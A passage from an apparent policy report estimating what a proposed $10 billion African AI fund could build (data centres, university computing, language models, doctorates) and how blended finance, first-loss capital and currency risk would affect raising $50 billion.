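The fund could also spend everything at the start, but it would then have nothing left for electricity or replacement chips. $10 billion would build and equip about 263 MW at Epoch AI's price or about 213 MW at Foxconn's, and either would increase Africa's present capacity by more than half. The fund could build more capacity if it didn't buy AI chips. According to the World Economic Forum, the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that Africa will need 1.5 GW to 2.2 GW by 2030, up from about 0.4 GW, and that construction would cost $10 billion to $20 billion. The fund could pay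 for the low end of that range if tenants brought their own computers.

A power station would cost much less than the data centre it served. At $3 million per megawatt, a generous allowance, a 150 MW gas plant for the fund's 100 MW site would cost $450 million, plus fuel. That is about an eighth of the cost of the data centre. Getting permits, a gas supply and equipment would be harder than paying for the plant, since backup generators alone can take 18 months to arrive. The fund could do little about household electricity, because $10 billion divided among the almost 600 million Africans without power is about $17 each.

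### What the largest technology companies spend

The spending gap between the fund and the largest technology companies is widening. The 14 largest listed data centre operators will invest about two-thirds more in 2026 than they did in 2025, according to Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF. If the fund spent $1 billion a year for ten years, each year's spending would equal about 12 hours of theirs.

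Individual companies also own far more chips than the fund could buy. Meta installed roughly 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs in 2024 alone, according to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center. The 100 MW data centre would hold about 25,600 newer, faster GPUs, but Meta and its competitors are buying those too.

Leading developers rarely publish the cost of training their models, so any current figure is rough. One estimate starts from the yearly cost of the computers. At $8.5 million per megawatt, a 1 GW data centre costs $8.5 billion a year. A developer that used all of it for three months to train one model would spend about $2.1 billion, before paying for researchers, data and failed experiments. The fund could afford four such training runs, with about $1.5 billion left over. Doing one of them on the 100 MW data centre would take two and a half years, and by then the model would be well behind its competitors.

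A fund that set out to build a frontier model would probably use up its money on one or two attempts.

### Why some African projects stalled and others went ahead

The best-known failure so far is a $1 billion data centre in Kenya. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced it in May 2024 for a site at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi. It was to run on geothermal energy, which supplies around 40% of Kenya's electricity and produces power day and night. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* estimates that carbon emissions from a cluster of 1,024 GPUs would be about a seventh as high in Kenya as in Bangladesh.

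The companies had hoped to open the data centre by May 2026. That month, Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to go ahead, after earlier reports that construction had not started. President William Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, saying that the data centre would need a third of Kenya's roughly 3,000 MW of generating capacity and that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country.

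Ruto's explanation does not fit the announced budget. A third of Kenya's capacity is about 1,000 MW, and an AI data centre of that size would cost about $38 billion at Epoch AI's price. With $1 billion, Microsoft and G42 could have built and equipped about 26 MW, which is less than 1% of Kenya's capacity. Ruto may have been thinking of a much larger expansion later. He was also using the project to argue for his own plan to raise money for power stations.

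A dispute over payment seems a better explanation. Microsoft wanted the Kenyan government to guarantee that public bodies would buy a fixed amount of computing capacity each year, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*, which cites Bloomberg. Kenyan businesses were too small a market to support a $1 billion data centre, and the government, short of money, would not commit to as much as Microsoft asked. This is consistent with Semafor's report that officials took a plan for the project to Kenya's Treasury in 2025 and the Treasury did not approve it.

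Kenya's information ministry insists that the project has not failed, and Microsoft and G42 may build something smaller. But by August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called it Microsoft's most stalled African project.

Amaco Energy Group, a Greek company, has since proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not connect to the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). That would remove Ruto's objection about power, but Amaco would still have to find customers for a project with a larger budget than Microsoft's.

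Cassava Technologies has made more progress, though more slowly than it planned. In March 2025 it agreed to install Nvidia's GPUs in its data centres, starting in South Africa by June 2025 and then expanding to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $700m AI data centre rollout* reported that 3,000 GPUs would come first, and another 12,000 over three to four years. In May 2026, almost a year after the June 2025 target, Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava in South Africa and Botswana, told ITWeb that the first deployment was in place in Cape Town and that the site would go live soon.

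It is unclear how much of the money Cassava has. Some reports describe a $700 million deal, but ISS African Futures' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa* says the company "aims to raise" that amount. Nvidia has bought shares in Cassava, according to TelecomTV's *Cassava gives its AI factories a local flavour*, and Google is also a shareholder.

The number of chips is also uncertain. Masiyiwa said in November 2025 that Cassava had acquired 12,000 GPUs, but six months later Suleman called 12,000 to 13,000 GPUs across the continent an "aspiration" that depended on demand, investment and capacity. Filling Cassava's 20 MW of space in Johannesburg with chips and networking at Epoch AI's price would cost about $520 million, roughly three-quarters of the $700 million meant for five countries.

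Cassava already owned data centres and more than 110,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, so to start it needed only to install chips and connect customers. It can also add chips gradually. The Kenyan project needed a new building and a large guaranteed customer before it could begin.

Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telecoms company Airtel Africa, sits between the two in scale. It began building a 44 MW data centre at Tatu City in Kenya in September 2025 and planned to finish it in 2026, according to Semafor. At the association's price for a standard building, the data centre would cost about $500 million before any AI chips. Nxtra's chief executive, Yashnath Issur, has said that a site of around 40 MW is large enough to lower costs and negotiate better long-term electricity contracts. Kenya's grid can supply a site of this size more easily than Microsoft's stalled project in the country.

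In April 2026 Microsoft announced $329 million for its cloud services in South Africa, where it already had customers and private companies buy enough computing that it does not need a government guarantee. Experts who discussed the Kenyan project in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) favoured smaller sites. This suggests that Adesina's fund would do better with several data centres of 20 MW to 50 MW, each with customers already signed up, than with one very large one.

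American export controls have mattered less than money and electricity. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, with no African country exempt. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, days before companies had to comply. Cassava's purchases show that an African company can get Nvidia's chips. The United States can still require licences for particular countries or buyers, so a fund planning to buy chips for several countries would need to check each country before signing a construction contract.

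### Languages, universities and start-ups

Adapting open-weight models would use little of the fund's money. Foxconn's figures for electricity and hardware wear imply that one of Nvidia's newest GPUs costs its owner about $6 per hour of use, if it is busy 71% of the time. A team that used 64 of them for four weeks to train an existing model further on Hausa or Amharic would spend about $260,000, or $2.6 million for ten attempts.

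Adapting a model to a new language would cost more in people than in chips. People have to record speakers, transcribe the recordings, correct the model's mistakes and test it with the farmers or nurses who will use it. The cost depends on how much text and speech already exists in the language. Even at $10 million per language, which should cover several years' work by a good-sized team, the fund could adapt models to 50 languages for $500 million.

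The fund should probably start with languages that companies neglect. Cassava Technologies plans to begin with Swahili and then add languages such as Zulu and Afrikaans, according to *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. Those languages have many speakers or relatively wealthy ones, so a business can hope to make money from them. A language with two million speakers, most of them poor, will need public money for much longer.

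The fund could also afford shared computing for universities. *The Africa AI Language Model Project*, from the mobile industry's trade association, GSMA, sets a target of ten regional computing centres and cheap GPU access for 5,000 developers a year. If each centre had 2 MW, the ten would hold about 5,000 of the newest GPUs and cost $1.7 billion over ten years at Epoch AI's rate, or perhaps $2 billion because small sites are less efficient. Giving 5,000 developers $1,000 of computing time a month would cost another $60 million a year, or $600 million over the decade.

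The university centres would attract users more easily than a commercial data centre, because researchers already want the computing time and would not have to pay full price. But the centres would earn very little, so their funders would have to keep paying, including for new chips every few years, or the equipment would soon be obsolete.

Doctoral programmes would have a similar problem finding supervisors. Sub-Saharan Africa produced only 0.83% of the world's AI publications between 2013 and 2024, according to Techweez (2026), so it has few researchers who can supervise new ones. If a four-year doctorate costs $30,000 a year for living expenses, fees, travel and supervision, 5,000 of them would cost $600 million. Spread over ten years, that would mean around 2,000 students at any one time. If each supervisor took five students, universities would need 400 supervisors and might struggle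 to find that many at first.

Some graduates would also leave. The Africa Data Centres Association reports that 67% of data centre operators in Nigeria call keeping skilled staff their main personnel problem, compared with 39% across Africa. AI researchers can probably find jobs abroad more easily than data centre staff can. The fund could pay for research posts as well as doctorates, since a graduate with a salary and access to GPUs has more reason to stay. That would raise the cost per person but might keep many more graduates in Africa.

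Start-ups could use only a small part of the money. African start-ups in and around AI raised about $100 million a year between 2021 and 2025, an amount the fund could match for ten years with $1 billion. If it invested all $10 billion in start-ups over those ten years, it would be putting in ten times as much each year as they recently raised, and it would probably run out of good companies. It could increase the amount later if the first investments did well.

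### Fitting the aims into $10 billion

The table shows one way to combine these projects with a 50 MW data centre, half the size of the earlier example. The language and doctorate costs are based on the allowances above, and real budgets could differ a good deal.

| Project | Size | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial data centre | 50 MW, chips replaced once | $3.3–3.8 billion |
| University computing centres | Ten, of 2 MW each | $2 billion |
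| Start-up investment | $100 million a year | $1 billion |
| Computing time for developers | 5,000 people a year | $0.6 billion |
| Doctorates | 5,000 | $0.6 billion |
| Adapting models | 50 languages | $0.5 billion |

These costs add up to between $8 billion and $8.5 billion. The remaining $1.5 billion to $2 billion would have to cover the data centre's staff and maintenance, the fund's managers, and the cost of any mistakes. The budget is tight but plausible, and it would give Africa most of what Adesina asked for in Lagos.

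Ten billion dollars would not pay for what Adesina asked for in Johannesburg. An advanced chip factory can cost more than the whole fund, and so could a serious attempt to keep up with the leading AI companies for ten years. Spending on robotics and cybersecurity would leave less money for everything in the table.

The commercial data centre is the most expensive item and the one private companies are most likely to build without help, as Nxtra is already doing. If the fund left it out, the other items would cost $4.7 billion, less than half of what Adesina proposed.

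## Where the money could come from, and how $10 billion could become $50 billion

The African Development Fund is the best guide to the size of a $10 billion request. It is the part of the African Development Bank that gives grants and cheap loans to 37 low-income and fragile countries, and it asks donors for new money every three years. In December 2025, 43 partners promised it $11 billion, the most it has ever raised, according to the African Development Bank's *African Development Fund mobilises a historic $11 billion* (2025). Adesina's fund would need almost as much as donors promised for three years of the African Development Fund's work in all 37 countries, including electricity, food and roads.

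Even the record was well below the first target of $25 billion, which the bank floated in 2024, when Adesina was still its president. Donors then cut their budgets, and by the end even a repeat of the previous round's $8.9 billion would have been considered a success, according to ACET's *Historic African Development Fund replenishment signals a new era for African-led development* (2025), a commentary from an African think tank. The negotiations took a year, although the fund dates from 1972 and its donors know it well. It has provided a little over $45 billion since then, less than Adesina wants to mobilise in ten years.

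Donors now have less to give. African Business' *OECD data shows brutal drop in development assistance* (2026) reports figures from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, showing that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, and that their direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%. Finland is giving the African Development Fund €45 million, less than last time, because of savings in its aid budget, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland to support sustainable economic growth and industrialisation in Africa*. A donor backing an AI fund would probably have to take the money from something else in Africa.

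### Possible investors

African governments have the strongest interest in the fund but very little cash. Twenty-three of them pledged a total of $182.7 million to the African Development Fund, five times as much as in the previous round, and 19 had never contributed before. Those pledges averaged about $8 million each, and their total equals less than 2% of what Adesina's fund needs. Because governments have low tax revenues and heavy debts, they could more easily offer land, electricity or a promise to buy computing time than cash. But even a promise to buy computing time can be more than a government can afford, as Microsoft found in Kenya.

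Development banks have far more to invest, but they need most of it back. Several have recently made large commitments to Africa. The Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa offered up to $800 million alongside the African Development Fund, and the OPEC Fund (2025), a development lender owned by oil-exporting countries, offered up to $2 billion between 2026 and 2030. The AI 10 Billion Initiative, which the African Development Bank launched with UNDP and others in February 2026, would compete with Adesina's fund for the same money.

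These banks also often choose the safer positions when they invest in funds, according to the OECD's *Navigating Concessionality in Structured Funds to De-risk Private Finance* (2026). The African Development Fund plans to start borrowing on financial markets, which ACET estimates could add $4 billion to $5 billion each round. But borrowed money has to earn enough to repay the lender, so it suits a data centre with tenants much better than a doctoral programme.

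Africa's sovereign wealth funds, which invest governments' savings, manage more than $100 billion, according to the Milken Institute's *From Capital to Catalyst* (2025). Filling Adesina's $10 billion fund would take about 10% of that, more than a prudent manager would put into one new fund. One per cent, or about $1 billion, is more plausible. Some sovereign funds also have to cover budget shortfalls when oil prices fall, so they keep part of their money in assets they can sell quickly. The funds also have their own plans for African development. At a forum in Abuja in 2025, they set out to mobilise $50 billion for it, the same sum Adesina named a year later, as allAfrica's *Nigeria* reported.

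Pension funds are harder to attract. They owe pensions in local currency, and regulators usually limit how much they can hold abroad or in companies not listed on a stock exchange. A Ghanaian regulator would count a data centre in Kenya as a foreign asset, so a fund for the whole continent might have to sell a separate bond in each country. Pension funds also have little experience of blended finance, in which public or charitable money makes an investment acceptable to private investors. Worldwide, pension funds and insurers put about $1.6 billion into such deals in one recent year, according to ImpactAlpha's *Institutional investors warm to blended climate finance*. Local investors of all kinds supply less than 20% of the money in blended finance, according to Convergence, a network that tracks the deals.

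Gulf states could probably make the largest initial contribution. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised $1 billion for AI in African education, health care and climate adaptation (Amonimo, 2025, *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa’s AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit*). The UAE invested more than $118 billion in Africa between 2020 and 2024, so it is used to the continent's risks. However, the country's aid agency is managing the AI money with the Abu Dhabi Exports Office, which exists to help UAE companies sell abroad. Presight, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, already has agreements with four African governments. If the UAE became the lead investor in Adesina's fund on similar terms, Africa might get its data centres and still depend on foreign suppliers.

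Technology companies are the richest potential contributors, but they have the least need for a fund. Amonimo reports that Amazon's cloud business has committed $1.7 billion through 2029. Meta vice-president Kojo Boakye has also spoken of a forthcoming investment in Africa's digital economy, according to the United Nations' *Beyond GABI 2025*. These companies usually prefer to own what they build, and a shared fund might finance their competitors. They could still join as tenants or suppliers. A supplier might contribute free cloud computing instead of cash, but the fund could use it only with that supplier.

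Foundations can accept a total loss, which makes them more valuable than their size suggests. In the deals that Convergence's *Blended Finance & Leveraging Concessionality* (2023) covers, they and other charities supplied 21% of the concessional money, which is money provided on easier terms than the market's. Their grants would suit language data and training better than data centres, but no big foundation grant programme for African AI is in sight yet. In *Statement From William Asiko*, Asiko of the Rockefeller Foundation called African countries' commitment to investing in their continent's future a challenge for other donors to match, but he named no sum.

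The fund would raise about $5 billion, half of what Adesina wants, if the UAE gave its whole $1 billion, the sovereign wealth funds gave 1% of their assets, and the two development lenders and the African governments matched what they had offered the African Development Fund. All of these investors would have to find the money on top of their existing promises or break those promises.

### The arithmetic of an anchor

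If A is the anchor and T the total, other investors have to supply T minus A. The mobilisation ratio they need to reach is:

(T − A) ÷ A

That gives 4 if the $50 billion includes the fund and 5 if it does not. The formula also works in reverse. If the fund achieves a ratio of r, the total is:

A × (1 + r)

At a ratio of 1, each dollar in the fund attracts one dollar of outside money, and the $10 billion becomes $20 billion. Each further point adds another $10 billion, so a fund that achieved a ratio of 3 instead of 4 would fall $10 billion short of its $50 billion target.

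Over ten years, a ratio of 4 means an average of $4 billion of outside money a year, and a ratio of 5 means $5 billion. The money would not arrive evenly, because a new fund needs time to find projects. If the yearly total started small and grew by the same amount each year, the fund would have to bring in about $7.3 billion in the tenth year to reach $40 billion overall.

Official lenders and aid agencies mobilised an average of $19.7 billion a year of private money for Africa between 2021 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Trends in private finance mobilisation* (2026). That money went to every sector, including banking, power, mining and farming. Adesina's $4 billion a year would equal about a fifth of that amount, for science and technology alone.

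The comparison is worse for digital projects. The world's main multilateral development banks (MDBs), each owned by several governments, mobilised $4.25 billion for communications across all low- and middle-income countries in 2024, according to their joint report, the MDB Task Force on Mobilization's *Mobilization of Private Finance 2024* (2026). Adesina would need nearly as much each year for Africa alone, although investment in some factories and laboratories could also count toward his total.

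None of this would apply if the $50 billion were a target for new spending from any source. Aliko Dangote could then meet it alone. allAfrica reported in October that he had outlined a $50 billion investment programme for 2026 to 2030, much of which would count as industrial transformation.

### What past deals achieved

Convergence studied 340 blended finance deals and found that each dollar of concessional money came with an average of $4.10 at market rates. That is close to the $4 per dollar Adesina needs to turn $10 billion into $50 billion. But only $1.80 of the $4.10 came from private investors. Most of the rest came from development banks investing on commercial terms, and many of the same banks would be obvious candidates to supply the anchor money.

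Ratios also vary widely around the averages. In the median deal, each concessional dollar came with just $0.60 of private money. Funds averaged $1.00, less than most other kinds of deal. Using Convergence's data on 140 funds from 2014 to 2023, the OECD found a private ratio of 1.21 for infrastructure funds that protect some investors from losses.

The table shows what each ratio would do to $10 billion.

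| What the ratio counts | Source | Ratio | $10 billion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money, median deal | Convergence | 0.6 | $16 billion |
| Private money, average for funds | Convergence | 1.0 | $20 billion |
| Private money, infrastructure funds | OECD | 1.21 | $22 billion |
| Private money, average deal | Convergence | 1.8 | $28 billion |
| All money at market rates, infrastructure funds | OECD | 2.26 | $33 billion |
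| All money at market rates, average deal | Convergence | 4.1 | $51 billion |
| Private money, telecoms infrastructure | Convergence | 5.4 | $64 billion |

Every ratio in the table is per dollar of concessional money. If Adesina's anchor also included ordinary investments seeking a full return, the same deals would produce a lower ratio for the anchor as a whole.

The telecoms figure is the most encouraging for data centres, which also sell digital services to paying customers. But private companies already pay for up to 95% of the world's telecoms infrastructure, and investors know the business well and need little persuasion. An African AI data centre is a newer kind of investment, and ordinary data centres in Africa outside South Africa have been slow to attract customers.

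Size might help too. Deals above $1 billion had an average ratio of 7.6, again counting all money at market rates. But few deals are that large, and a $10 billion fund would be far larger than anything in this market. The median blended fund was worth $135 million in 2024, according to the pensions magazine IPE. Devex's *Blended finance shrinks slightly in 2024, but aid cuts cloud its future* reported that all 123 blended finance deals that year totaled about $18.3 billion, down from $23.1 billion in 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, all the funds that donors backed in developing countries attracted about $42 billion of private money, and Adesina's fund would have to attract nearly as much by itself.

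How much money the fund could mobilise would also depend heavily on which countries it chose. The banks' joint report gives no ratios, but it shows that in 2024 the banks mobilised $102.1 billion in middle-income countries, 31% more than the year before. They mobilised $6.6 billion in low-income countries, down from the $10.2 billion reported in the International Finance Corporation's *Mobilization of Private Finance by MDBs and DFIs* (2025). The OECD, which groups countries differently, found that 69% of mobilised money went to middle-income countries between 2021 and 2024 and only 8% to the least developed ones.

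A fund that needed a ratio of 4 would therefore have good reason to invest in South Africa, Egypt, Morocco and Kenya, where it could reach its target faster. But it would then do less for countries such as Niger or Malawi, where investors are scarcest.

### What counts as mobilised money

The development banks classify the private money in their projects as directly or indirectly mobilised. A bank mobilises money directly when it plays an active part in persuading an investor to join, and it needs evidence of that role, such as a fee or a signed mandate. Indirect mobilisation covers the rest of the private money in a project that the bank helps to finance, including what the company behind the project spends.

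A company building a $100 million data centre might put in $60 million of its own, borrow $20 million from a development bank, and borrow another $20 million from a commercial bank that the development bank recruited. The development bank has then mobilised $20 million directly and $60 million indirectly. The $80 million total is a ratio of 4 to 1 to its own loan, but if only the direct money counts, the ratio is 1 to 1. Adesina's fund could hit its target or badly miss it with the same projects, depending on which definition it used.

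In 2024 the African Development Bank counted $1.38 billion of private money mobilised for infrastructure, of which it had mobilised only $101 million directly. Across all sectors it counted $4.3 billion, a little over half of it mobilised directly. The bank also says that each dollar in the African Development Fund brings in more than $2.50, but that figure includes co-financing from other public lenders.

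Critics worry about double counting. If two development banks each lent $10 million to the data centre and each claimed all $80 million of private money, they would report a total of $160 million. The MDB Task Force on Mobilization replies that its members exchange information on projects and divide the private money in proportion to what each has committed, so here each bank would claim $40 million. It accepts that some double counting may remain but considers the amount insignificant. That answer is reasonable for a single project, but a fund adds another level at which money can be counted, because some investors put money into the fund and others into the projects it supports. The AI 10 Billion Initiative could also claim some of the same projects.

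Under the banks' rules, a sovereign wealth fund that invests mainly for profit also counts as private, even though a government owns it. If Abu Dhabi's or Nigeria's fund joined, the organisers could report its contribution as private money. They would still have raised the money, but it would not prove that private investors had become willing to back African AI.

Under different rules, the OECD counted $77 billion of mobilised private money in 2024, against the banks' $108.7 billion for low- and middle-income countries. Its total is lower even though it also includes aid agencies and other lenders. Development banks account for 71% of the money the OECD counted over 2021 to 2024, according to its *Private Finance Mobilisation Report 2026* (2026). The G20 has asked the banks to count more kinds of private money while reducing double counting, and the banks were due to publish a new method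 in 2026.

Additionality, the extent to which an investment would not have happened without public help, is a more serious difficulty because bookkeeping cannot establish it. The banks admit that their link to indirect money is "less concrete", though they argue that their early investment and project design prepare the way for other investors. The OECD's method assumes that private investors would not have invested otherwise. That may be the only practical way to compile the statistics, since nobody can observe what investors would have done, but it makes the statistics poor evidence that public money caused the investment.

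Convergence warns that a high ratio may mean public money went to easy deals that needed no subsidy. In Devex's *More blended finance doesn't always mean more development outcomes*, a critic complains that development financiers add some cheap money to a deal, report the ratio and repeat. Suppose Adesina's fund put $10 million into Amazon's next African data centre. It could report a very high ratio even though Amazon would have built the data centre anyway.

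Publishing the terms of each deal would help outsiders judge it. The OECD found that the International Finance Corporation was the only lender it examined that did this consistently, including how much subsidy each project received. Adesina's fund could do the same from the start at little cost.

### Who loses money first

Investors who doubted the fund's prospects would want protection before they supplied $40 billion. The usual method is to divide a fund into layers, or tranches. Donors or foundations usually provide the bottom layer, called first-loss capital, which absorbs losses before the others do. Pension funds and insurers take the top layer, which is repaid first, and development banks often take the middle one.

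Suppose the whole $10 billion is first-loss capital, other investors add $40 billion, and the investments lose 15% of their value. The total loss is:

$50 billion × 15% = $7.5 billion

The anchor bears the whole $7.5 billion loss and has $2.5 billion left, while the other investors get their full $40 billion back. In a fund without layers, every investor would lose 15%, or $1.5 billion for the anchor and $6 billion for the others.

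| Loss on the $50 billion | Anchor loses | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion (25%) | nothing |
| 15% | $7.5 billion (75%) | nothing |
| 20% | $10 billion (100%) | nothing |
| 30% | $10 billion (100%) | $5 billion (12.5%) |

Until its money runs out, the anchor loses 5% of it for every 1% the whole fund loses, because the fund is five times (1 + r) the size of the anchor's contribution. Attracting more outside money per dollar therefore increases the anchor's risk. If r were 1, the same 15% loss would cost the anchor $3 billion, and it could continue operating.

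After losing $7.5 billion, the fund would have $2.5 billion left, which at the same ratio would support a second round of only $12.5 billion. If it earned 8% a year and spent nothing, it would take 18 years to grow back to $10 billion. Good investments elsewhere might make up some of the loss, but the fund's backers should treat first-loss capital as money they may be able to use only once.

The anchor would be weaker still if it also paid for things that earn little or nothing. University computing centres, developers' computing time, doctorates and language models would cost about $3.7 billion on the earlier estimates. That would leave $6.3 billion to protect $40 billion, a ratio of more than 6 to 1. A 15% loss on the remaining $46.3 billion would be about $6.9 billion, enough to use up the rest of the anchor and cost the other investors about $600 million.

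Development banks could share the risk. If donors supplied $3 billion of first-loss capital and development banks supplied the next $7 billion, a $7.5 billion loss would wipe out the donors' money and cost the banks $4.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of their stake. Donors might find $3 billion more easily than $10 billion, but lenders that prefer the safest layer are unlikely to accept that risk.

The evidence that first-loss capital attracts investors is decent but less clear than the OECD suggests. Between 2016 and 2023, donors made 259 commitments to the riskiest layers of funds, which brought in $14.2 billion of private money, or about $55 million per commitment. Their 971 commitments to funds without layers brought in about $24 million each. The OECD concludes that safer layers are much less effective at attracting private money, but the 111 commitments to those layers brought in about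 $46 million each, close to the figure for the riskiest layers. The commitments also varied in size, so a proper comparison would need the amount of private money raised per dollar committed.

In large deals, much depends on whether other public investors take part. Among blended deals above $100 million, the ratio was 5.1 when a development bank also invested at market rates and 2.5 when none did. Some of that difference is the development banks' own money, but their presence may also reassure private investors.

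Too much protection would waste money by giving investors a subsidy they did not need. Guarantees are one way to use less cash, because the guarantor pays only if a borrower defaults. They already account for 31% of the private money mobilised in Africa, according to the OECD. But investors have to believe the guarantor will pay, and an established development bank could make that promise more credibly than a new fund.

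### Dollar debts and local income

Many of the investors who could supply the other $40 billion hold dollars and want dollars back. A Nigerian data centre would earn much of its income in naira, so if the naira fell, its dollar debt would become more expensive to repay even if every customer paid on time.

Dangote's oil refinery is an extreme example. While he was building it, the exchange rate went from about 136 naira to the dollar to as much as 1,800, and about 90% of his group's revenue was in naira, according to allAfrica. A company that owed $10 million a year would have needed 1.36 billion naira to pay it at the first rate and 18 billion at the second. Dangote could not easily get a loan secured on the project, so he financed it on the strength of his whole group, but a start-up or a new data centre company has no such group behind it.

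Smaller falls are dangerous too. If a currency loses a third of its dollar value, the cost of a dollar debt in local currency rises by half. Replacement chips also become more expensive for AI companies, which have to buy them in dollars.

A fall in a country's currency hurts every borrower there at the same time. Suppose the fund and its partners had lent 30% of their $50 billion in one country, and a currency crisis destroyed half the value of those loans. That alone would produce the 15% loss in the example above and use up three-quarters of the anchor. Spreading the money among many companies in that country would not help much, though spreading it among countries would.

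The fund could lend in naira, but its own investors would then bear the loss if the naira fell. It could insure against a fall, but this is expensive for the currencies that most need it. Its data centres could charge in dollars, which would suit foreign tenants but drive away local start-ups. The neatest solution is to borrow from African pension funds, which owe their pensions in local currency and so would be happy to be repaid in it. This makes them more useful to the fund than the amount they could invest would suggest, despite the limits on what they can buy.

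### How Adesina courts global investors

Adesina has already argued to investors that they overestimate the danger of African assets and underestimate the returns. In the speech that launched the Global Africa Investment Summit in February 2026, Adesina (2026) said that Africa had about 30% of the world's known mineral reserves but received less than 5% of the capital going into those sectors. He attributed the gap to "mispricing" rather than risk.

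He blamed the way deals happen. Investors have to go from country to country, often with incomplete information and no agreed way to value assets, which makes their research expensive. The Global Africa Investment Summit is meant to solve this by preparing state assets for sale or investment and presenting them in a standard form. According to its brochure, the summit helps at each stage, from finding and valuing an asset to closing the deal, and gives some investors a "right of first look", though lawyers and bankers cost extra. It lists data centres among the assets it might handle, so part of an AI programme could pass through it.

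OECD findings partly support Adesina's diagnosis. The OECD found that investors lack data on how past deals performed, and that funds sometimes offer protection against risks that are smaller than their reputation suggests. But Adesina's mineral figures do not prove that investors misprice risk. Dangote said in October that mining companies often blame unreliable electricity for their failure to process minerals near the mines, and investors who stay away for that reason have priced the risk correctly.

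First-loss capital would test Adesina's theory that investors exaggerate the risk. If he is right, losses will be small, the anchor will survive, and later funds will need less protection. If not, the anchor will take the losses first, so its backers would in effect be betting that he judges the risk better than the market does.

Adesina also called the presence of African heads of state at the launch "a risk-mitigating signal to global capital". Their presence may well reassure an investor who needs a permit soon, but it gives less assurance to one who will own a data centre for 15 years, under several later governments.

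The summit could help with the anchor in another way, though Adesina has not publicly suggested it. A government short of cash could sell investors a share of a port's future income and put the proceeds into the AI fund. He has argued that Africa can "monetise returns while keeping control" of its assets, according to Channel Africa. But the government would give up fairly dependable income for a riskier investment, and its finance ministry would need convincing.

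Adesina promised that the summit would present only high-quality assets with visible revenues, strong policy control and clear demand. A data centre in Johannesburg with signed tenants could meet those conditions, but a new one in a country with few customers could not, nor could a university computing centre or a model for a language spoken by two million poor people. By Adesina's standards, much of what he wants Africa to build would have to rely on donors and governments.

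## Other Africa-wide funds: how they were set up and what they have delivered

Many of the governments and donors whose support Adesina would need have already endorsed similar plans. In April 2025, African officials declared a $60 billion AI fund, and in February 2026 the African Development Bank and UNDP launched a $10 billion AI programme. Neither group appears to have announced any committed money. Africa50, an infrastructure investor that African governments and the bank set up, has raised money and earned a return on it, though on a much smaller scale.

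### The $60 billion fund declared in Kigali

Ministers and officials from 52 countries signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025, at the end of a two-day summit in Kigali, Rwanda. The African Union and Smart Africa, an alliance of governments that promotes digital technology, also signed. AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists all of the African Development Bank's 54 African members as signatories except the Democratic Republic of Congo and Tanzania.

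The declaration covers the fund in two sentences. The first says that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund "will be established" with public, private and philanthropic money. The second says it should invest in AI infrastructure, African AI companies, training and research. Most of the other commitments begin with "We shall", which makes the signatories responsible for them, but the declaration doesn't say who will set up the fund. It also names no owner, manager, contributor or opening date.

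allAfrica reported from the summit that the fund was to lift 11 million people out of poverty and create 500,000 jobs a year by 2030. Neither target is in the declaration, and allAfrica did not report how the organisers had worked them out.

The $60 billion looks far beyond what the signatories could pay. If governments supplied a third of it and companies and foundations the rest, the 52 countries would owe an average of about $385 million each. Later that year, the African governments that contributed to the African Development Fund pledged about $8 million each.

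The signatories also endorsed an Africa AI Council, and Smart Africa's board formally set it up that November. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs the board, which includes 42 African heads of state. The council has 15 members, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025). Seven are technology ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include the Gates Foundation's Africa director, Lelapa AI co-founder Vukosi Marivate, and executives from Google, Microsoft and the telecoms company Orange.

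The council has investment as one of its six themes, but its task is to make recommendations. It has no money of its own, and the declaration does not put it in charge of the fund. Press reports have often assumed that the council would be in charge. One of them, News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (January 2026), described the fund as "largely on paper".

News Ghana found no binding formula for contributions, no public timetable, and no decision on how to divide the cost between governments, development banks and private investors. In May 2025, a Senegalese official had predicted that nothing concrete would happen before the next African Union summit because the arrangements for running the fund were unclear. A Moroccan representative was more hopeful because someone had at least estimated the cost. By early December 2026, no government, bank or company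 seems to have announced a contribution.

The Kigali summit did produce one funded agreement. The Gates Foundation pledged $7.5 million to start an AI hub in Rwanda, beginning with projects in health care, farming and education. The sum is tiny compared with the $60 billion fund, but the agreement had a donor, a host government and a defined project, all of which the fund lacked.

### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

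The African Development Bank (AfDB) and UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi, aiming to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035. AfDB's *African Development Bank, UNDP and partners launch the AI 10 Billion Initiative* (2026) lists start-ups, regional data infrastructure, government policy and skills as the main uses, with a mix of equity and debt. African Business' *Africa Unveils $10bn AI Plan to Power Digital Transformation* adds research centres and warns that much will depend on how openly the organisers select projects.

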